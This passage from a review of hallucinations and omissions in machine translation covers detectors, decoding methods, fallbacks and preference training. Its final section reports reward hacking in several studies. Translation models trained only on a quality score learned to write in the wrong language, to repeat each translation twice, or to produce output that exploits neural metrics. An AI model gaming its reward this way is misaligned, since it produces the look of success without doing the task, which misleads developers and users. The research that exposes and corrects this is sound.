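Here $r$ is the hallucination rate, $c$ is the share of hallucinations that the detector catches, and $f$ is the share of other translations that it wrongly flags. If $r$ were 10%, as in some low-resource directions, 91% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

The share of correct alarms in a test therefore depends on how many failures the test set contains. In Vasileva and Sim's WMT 2024 set, 1.1% of the translations were overgenerations. There, 89% of the alignment detector's alarms were correct, so it wrongly flagged about 7 of the 4,847 translations without overgeneration. If it performed equally well on text with one overgeneration in 3,000 sentences, only about 19% of its alarms would be correct. The true figure would probably be lower, because the set left out translations of middling quality.

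A detector can save work even when most of its alarms are false. In the first example, a person who checks the 309 flagged translations finds 9 of the 10 hallucinations without reading all 30,000. Automatically deleting every flagged translation would be a bad idea, because about 300 of them are not hallucinations.

A stricter limit can greatly reduce false alarms. Tang and colleagues flagged only 39 of about half a million English–German translations, and checks by native speakers suggest that about 5 of these were false alarms. But such a strict limit misses small inventions and an unknown number of larger ones.

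Another option is to raise an alarm only when two detectors agree. If a second detector were as good as the one in the first example and made its mistakes independently, the pair would catch about 8 of the 10 hallucinations and raise only 3 false alarms. Real detectors don't make independent mistakes, but Guerreiro and colleagues found some support for the approach. Several detectors usually flagged the same hallucination, while most correct translations that set off any detector set off only one. The choice of detector matters, though, since requiring COMET-QE to agree would have discarded nearly 80% of the hallucinations that log-probability found.

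### What readers can notice

Someone who can't read the source can still easily spot some failures, such as an endlessly repeated phrase, a refusal or text in the wrong language. Dale and colleagues left incomprehensible output out of HalOmi partly because readers can recognise it without the source and so are unlikely to be misled by it. A fluent hallucination is likely to stand out only if it doesn't fit its context.

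Readers have even less chance of noticing an omission. Vamvas and Sennrich's review showed that professional translators miss some even when they compare both texts, so a reader who sees only the translation would probably miss many more.

The detector studies relied on people who could read both languages and didn't measure how often other readers notice fluent errors or how much those readers trust the translation. Vamvas and Sennrich recommended testing whether highlighting omissions helps translators, and cited earlier work suggesting that word-by-word warnings need to be more accurate to be useful.

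Readers could compare translations from two different services. Guerreiro and colleagues found that most hallucinations were unstable, in that small random changes to the network often produced a quite different translation. If one translation includes "two tablets" and the other has no number, the reader knows to ask someone who can read the original. Agreement is less informative because LLMs often fail on the same sentences, so both services could leave out the same difficult phrase.

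## What reduces the failures, and at what cost?

Training an LLM translator on pairs of faithful and hallucinated translations produced the largest measured reduction, removing about 96% of severe hallucinations with almost no loss in general quality. Omissions and small additions are harder to reduce. Several methods make translation slower, and training a model to maximise an automatic quality score can teach it errors that the score does not detect.

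### Cleaner data and reconstruction

Mismatched sentence pairs can cause hallucinations, so developers of encoder-decoder translators tried to remove such pairs from the training data. Common filters have limited success, and stricter ones also discard good translations, which is a serious loss for a language that has few. But better data helps, as Dankers and Raunak found when they trained teacher systems further on good examples.

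Other researchers changed the training task to include reconstruction, in which a system has to recover the source sentence from its own translation. This is possible only if the translation keeps the meaning. Müller and colleagues first had the system recover the source from the decoder's hidden states, but this was too easy, probably because the network could store a copy of the source there. They then had it use the translated words instead.

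They tested reconstruction and two other methods on the German–English system that they had trained only on medical documents.

| Training method | Hallucinations on unfamiliar text | BLEU on unfamiliar text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 35% | 11.7 |
| Splitting words into tokens in varying ways | 37% | 11.2 |
| Distillation from a teacher of the same size | 33% | 13.1 |
| Reconstruction | 29% | 12.5 |

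Reconstruction reduced hallucinations the most, but distillation had the highest BLEU score. A developer who looked only at BLEU would therefore have picked distillation, even though it was less effective against hallucinations. Reconstruction left BLEU on medical text unchanged but made translations of unfamiliar text less fluent. The drop from 35% to 29% is about 24 of 400 translations, so chance could explain part of it. In the sentence about Turkish production, the new output no longer mentioned hamster cells, but it called Turkey "thekei".

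### Choosing among several translations

A system can also write several translations of a sentence and keep the best one. Müller and colleagues generated 50 candidates and scored each of them as follows:

$$\text{score} = p(y \mid x)^{a}\; p(x \mid y)^{b}\; p(y)^{c}$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the usual probability of the translation $y$ given the source $x$, $p(x \mid y)$ is the probability of the source when the system translates in the opposite direction, and $p(y)$ measures how natural the translation is as English. The weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ were 0.6, 0.32 and 0.08 for the system trained with reconstruction. The term $p(x \mid y)$ penalises both hallucination and omission, because a sentence about kidney patients makes "But be subtle about it" a very unlikely source, and a translation that lacks a clause makes the full source less likely.

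This raised BLEU from 61.5 to 62.8 on medical text but only from 12.5 to 13.0 on unfamiliar text. Müller and colleagues suggest the gain on unfamiliar text was small because they had set the weights using medical text and because the 50 candidates may have been too similar to each other. They did not count hallucinations after this step.

Random sampling produces more varied candidates. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* compared beam search with minimum Bayes risk decoding, which picks the candidate most similar to the others. Minimum Bayes risk decoding scored higher on chrF++ in six of seven translation directions, but never by more than 1 point, which is a small gain given that NLLB-200 had to generate 256 candidates per sentence.

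Generating new candidates only when a detector flags a translation saves computation. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* did this for the German–English system from 2022, switching off random parts of the network to vary the output. Choosing the candidate with the highest source contribution worked about as well as choosing with the quality estimator COMET-QE, so the system could repair its output without a second model.

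### Source-contrastive decoding

A hallucinated sentence is often about as probable with a random source as with the real one. Sennrich, Vamvas and Mohammadshahi (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding*, used this to change how beam search scores a translation:

$$\text{score}(y) = \sum_{i} \log\Big(p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x) - \lambda\, p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x')\Big)$$

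Here $x$ is the real source, $x'$ is a random sentence from the same collection, and $\lambda$, which was 0.7 in the main tests, sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that, for the German sentence about the doctor, "museum" has a probability of 0.4 as the next word and "doctor" has 0.3. With a random source, "museum" still has 0.4, but "doctor" has only 0.01. After the subtraction, "museum" scores 0.12 and "doctor" about 0.29, so "doctor" now ranks higher.

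Language-contrastive decoding applies the same method to off-target translation. It subtracts 0.1 times the probability that the model would give the token if asked to translate into the wrong language.

Sennrich and colleagues tested both methods on SMaLL100 and the smallest M2M-100 model in 57 mostly low-resource directions. They counted outputs that shared almost nothing with the reference and outputs with excessive repetition. The first count is a rough measure that includes text in the wrong language.

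| Method | M2M-100, almost no overlap | M2M-100, repetitive | SMaLL100, almost no overlap | SMaLL100, repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary beam search | 7.3% | 9.3% | 5.6% | 5.9% |
| Source-contrastive | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Source- and language-contrastive | 1.2% | 0.7% | 1.8% | 1.5% |

BLEU rose by only 0.2 to 0.3 points in these tests. Hallucinations tend to be too long, and BLEU penalises short output, so a few overlong ones can raise a system's score.

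The method has drawbacks. In high-resource directions, where the models already had almost no such failures, quality fell slightly (from 61.3 to 60.7 on chrF2 for M2M-100). Source-contrastive decoding used alone also increased the number of M2M-100 outputs that were in English instead of the requested language, from 260 to 375 out of 57,684. Decoding is slower because the model has to compute probabilities for at least two inputs at every step. A developer might therefore use the method only for languages in which hallucinations are common.

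For LLM translators, Sennrich and colleagues tested only the language-contrastive version. The chat versions of Llama 2 often wrote English when asked for German. Contrasting the request with one for English reduced this error, and overall quality improved until the weight on the contrast exceeded 0.7. Zhang and colleagues' similar correction reduced hallucinations in Llama 2, but they tested it on sentences the model had translated badly.

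### Switching to another system

When a detector flags a translation, the software can send the sentence to a different system. Tang and colleagues tried this on the hallucinations of their LLM translator, ALMA-7B-R. The fallback, a 3.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB-200, acceptably translated 96.5% of the sentences on average, but only 86.9% for Chinese.

On ordinary news sentences, NLLB-200 hallucinated in 1.74% of translations, about 14 times as often as ALMA (0.127%). It still worked as a fallback for ALMA because the two systems mostly failed on different sentences.

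NLLB-200 and ALMA failed on the same sentences more often than chance would predict. NLLB-200 hallucinated on about 0.05% of all sentences translated into Russian, but on 2.6% of those where ALMA had failed (about 5 of 186). For Chinese, the figures were about 8% and 13%. Some sentences are apparently hard for both systems, perhaps because they contain unusual elements such as web addresses.

Systems with a common origin are likely to share more failures, because they can learn the same faults from the same data, as the M2M-100 models did with toxic text. Even LLMs from different developers often failed on the same HalloMTBench texts. A fallback system with a different design and training data is therefore a better choice than a larger model from the same family.

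Retrying with the same model worked even better. Tang and colleagues sampled 40 translations from ALMA for each sentence it had failed on and kept the one that LaBSE rated closest in meaning to the source. This repaired 99.6% of the failures, so ALMA could nearly always produce an acceptable translation of these sentences. The true figure may be a little lower, because LaBSE and the detector used to check the repairs both measure similarity of meaning and could miss the same errors.

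Both approaches need a detector to check every translation, and users wait longer whenever it flags one. Neither can repair errors the detector misses, such as a single invented adjective.

### Prompting, self-checking and reasoning

Changing the prompt takes almost no effort, but the results are mixed. Asking for only the translation worked quite well to reduce added comments, but Llama 3.1 8B refused more often when told to keep profanity. When Sennrich and colleagues added an example translation to the prompt, Llama 2's translations improved, but the model still often wrote English instead of German.

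When an LLM matched Pali scriptures with existing English translations, a further check recovered some missing text. But the model was copying English text, and a missing passage is easier to notice than an invented detail in a new translation. A model that checks its own work may also overlook the errors it tends to make.

The evidence on reasoning before translating is just as mixed, and Qian and Scherrer's study of it measured quality, not hallucinations.

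### Preference training

Preference training shows a model two translations of the same sentence and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Tang and colleagues used it to teach ALMA to avoid its own hallucinations, in four steps:

1. ALMA translated 27 million English news sentences, between 2 million and 10 million for each of five languages.
2. A detector flagged the translations that were far from their source in meaning. These became the rejected translations.
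3. ALMA wrote 40 new candidates for each flagged sentence, and the one closest in meaning to the source became the preferred translation if it passed the detector. This left 16,612 pairs.
4. The researchers trained ALMA further on the pairs.

The training method, contrastive preference optimisation, minimises this loss for each pair:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_p \mid x)}{\pi(y_d \mid x)}\right) - \log \pi(y_p \mid x)$$

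Here $\pi(y_p \mid x)$ and $\pi(y_d \mid x)$ are the model's probabilities for the preferred and the rejected translation. The function $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the hallucination is more probable, with a log-probability of −15 against −20 for the faithful translation. The first term is then about 0.97. If training lowers the hallucination's log-probability to −25 and raises the faithful translation's to −15, the first term falls to 0.31. The second term falls whenever the faithful translation becomes more probable, regardless of the hallucination's probability. Tang and colleagues also gave more weight to pairs that differed more in quality.

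Both terms turned out to be necessary.

| Training | Average hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.127% |
| First term only | 3.556% |
| Second term only | 0.078% |
| Both terms | 0.005% |

When trained with the first term alone, ALMA produced 83,836 hallucinations in Russian, up from 186 before training. This may have happened because a model can satisfy that term by making both translations less probable, as long as the rejected one drops further.

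On a separate test set of about half a million sentences, total hallucinations across the five languages fell from 2,994 to 120. The average COMET score fell from 81.8 to 80.8, but adding the general preference data from ALMA's earlier training brought it back to 81.6 without raising the average hallucination rate. In French, Italian and Spanish, which were not in the preference data, the average hallucination rate also fell, from 0.273% to 0.030%. Overall quality in these three languages barely changed, except for a small drop in French.

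These results concern severe failures, and 58% to 86% of the original hallucinations, depending on the language, were oscillatory. The improvement may therefore come more from stopping repetition than from preventing invented details. When Tang and colleagues set the detector to include somewhat milder cases, hallucinations fell by 75% instead of 96%. They used the same detector to select the training pairs and measure the result, which could make the method look better than it is, but a separate check for repeated phrases also showed a large improvement.

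Finding examples takes the most work. ALMA had to translate more than 1,600 sentences for each usable pair, and a model that fails less often would have to translate even more. But after training, the model translates at its normal speed and needs no detector.

### Rewarding complete translations

Tang and colleagues' method depends on a detector that mostly finds severe failures. In *Word Alignment as Preference for Machine Translation*, Wu, Nagata and colleagues (2024) built preference pairs to teach completeness as well. For each source sentence, they collected a human translation, one from ChatGPT and one from DeepL (or Google Translate for Icelandic). Alignment software calculated each translation's coverage, the share of source words with a counterpart in the translation. They used the translation with the highest coverage as the preferred example and the one with the lowest as the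 rejected example.

They discarded pairs with nearly equal coverage or nearly the same meaning. They also discarded preferred translations that seemed to copy the source, since a copied word aligns perfectly with itself. Most of the preferred translations came from ChatGPT, and a large share of the human ones were rejected. Some of those may have been poor, but coverage also penalises reasonable omissions.

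Wu and colleagues used the pairs to train ALMA-13B, a larger model from the same family as Tang and colleagues'. Three volunteers then compared the old and new translations of 100 Chinese sentences without knowing which model had produced each one.

| Judgement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No omission | 56% | 80% |
| No hallucination | 64% | 75.7% |
| Full omission | 4.3% | 0% |
| Full hallucination | 3.7% | 0% |

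The larger gain for omissions makes sense, because this coverage score counts source words and doesn't directly penalise additions. The improvement on ordinary text is probably much smaller. The 100 hardest sentences were those with the lowest COMET scores for the original model, so almost any change would have helped on some of them. Averaged over ten translation directions, GPT-4's own coverage rating rose by 5.0 points out of 100 on these sentences, but only 1.2 points on the 500 hardest. On the whole test set, BLEU rose slightly and COMET fell slightly.

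In *M2PO*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that alignment methods often sacrifice general quality in this way. They also found that training on quality scores alone is a problem, because a fluent translation with a large omission could score higher than one with a minor error. Two leading quality estimators scored very good and very bad translations in HalOmi reliably, but not those that kept between about 30% and 80% of the source content.

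Their reward combines the two kinds of judgement:

$$\text{reward} = \text{quality score} \times \text{faithfulness grade}$$

The quality score runs from 0 to 100. An LLM assigns the faithfulness grade, which is 1.0 for a full match with the source, 0.7 or 0.3 for partial matches, and 0.1 for no match. A fluent translation with a quality score of 90 and a large omission might get a grade of 0.3, for a reward of 27 (90 × 0.3). A plainer but complete translation with a quality score of 80 would get a grade of 1.0, for a reward of 80.

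During training, M2PO gradually gives more weight to the model's own confidence, which tracked faithfulness more consistently than the quality estimators did. It also ranks eight candidate translations and forms four pairs, matching the best with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and so on. Ordinary preference training compares only the best with the worst, so the model seldom sees partial errors, which usually rank in between.

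Wang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter translation model on about 20,000 source texts, covering both directions between English and Chinese, German or Japanese. Partial errors occurred in 3.0% of its translations, compared with 6.1% after ordinary preference training. In a blind evaluation of 450 translations, experts judged that 89.1% fully matched the source, up from 72.7%. GPT-4o mini, which had written half of the training candidates, reached 87.1%. The researchers deliberately included many difficult cases in the sample, so the roughly 11% of translations that did not fully match the source is not the error rate on ordinary text.

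The experts' average rating of general quality also rose, from 3.53 to 4.37 out of 5, so rewarding faithfulness does not have to lower quality, at least in these four languages. The researchers did not test the method on low-resource languages or much larger models. Training took about two hours on one graphics processor, but an LLM first had to grade around 160,000 candidates.

### When the score can't see the error

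An automatic metric that measures translation quality well can still be a poor target to optimize. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) describes systems that used COMET-QE to choose among candidate translations. Their COMET scores improved in every test, but human raters found the translations markedly worse. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used COMET to choose translations between German and English and found that it wasn't sensitive enough to wrong numbers and names. A system that relied on COMET might therefore choose a fluent sentence with the wrong number of tablets. Training COMET on artificial examples of such errors did not fully solve the problem.

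Newer metrics are much better at detecting severe failures. On the German–English data from 2022, the largest version of *xCOMET* (2023) scored more than 90% of the fully detached hallucinations below 10 out of 100. But in reinforcement learning, a model tries many outputs and learns to repeat whatever scores well, so it can exploit weaknesses in the metric that an ordinary test doesn't reveal, which researchers call reward hacking.

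Training a translation model only to raise a quality estimator's score can make it write in the wrong language. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters, on text in many languages without human translations. The only reward was the score from MetricX, a leading quality estimator whose scale runs from −25 (worst) to 0. The share of outputs in the wrong language rose from 7.7% before training to 92.4% after.

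The MetricX reward gave good scores to several kinds of bad output. When the task was to translate an English sentence about gymnastics into Chinese, it gave a Korean translation −2.36 and an English paraphrase −3.08. A Chinese translation with an invented clause about athletes not having to worry about safety scored even higher, at −2.05. A much smaller model learned to write each translation twice, and MetricX apparently treated the second copy as a human reference that the first one matched.

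To close these gaps, Liu and colleagues gave any output in the wrong language the minimum score of −25. For other outputs, they added a word-alignment score to MetricX. This score depends on the share of source words with a counterpart in the output and the share of output words with a counterpart in the source, so it penalises both omissions and additions.

| Model | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | BLEU | xCOMET |
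|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.7% | 83.0 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| MetricX only | 92.4% | 40.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79.1 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 4.4% | 65.2 | 18.1 | 70.3 |

BLEU here means spBLEU, and the quality scores are for translations out of seven languages. xCOMET gives the lowest possible score to output in the wrong language. The human references averaged 62.0 tokens, but the 40-token average does not measure how much content was missing, because most of that output was in another language, which may need fewer tokens.

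The third row shows a less obvious failure. With the language check, xCOMET rose by 5 points, but BLEU fell below its original level, and the outputs were much longer than the references because the model was adding text. A developer who relied on xCOMET alone would have preferred this model to the final one. BLEU is a crude measure, but human raters also favoured the final model over the original. For Azerbaijani–Portuguese, they preferred its translations in 42% of cases and rated 34% as equal. For English–Kannada, the figures were 51% and 39%.

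Whether reinforcement learning makes output in the wrong language more common depends on what the reward measures. The same method raised the rate to 92.4% with one reward and lowered it to about 4% with another. These results do not show which rewards the developers of commercial models use.

The problem also occurs in speech translation. *Hierarchical Policy Optimization for Simultaneous Translation of Unbounded Speech* (2026) trained a model to translate speech while the speaker was still talking. One version learned to exploit the neural quality scores, which can rate nonsensical output highly.
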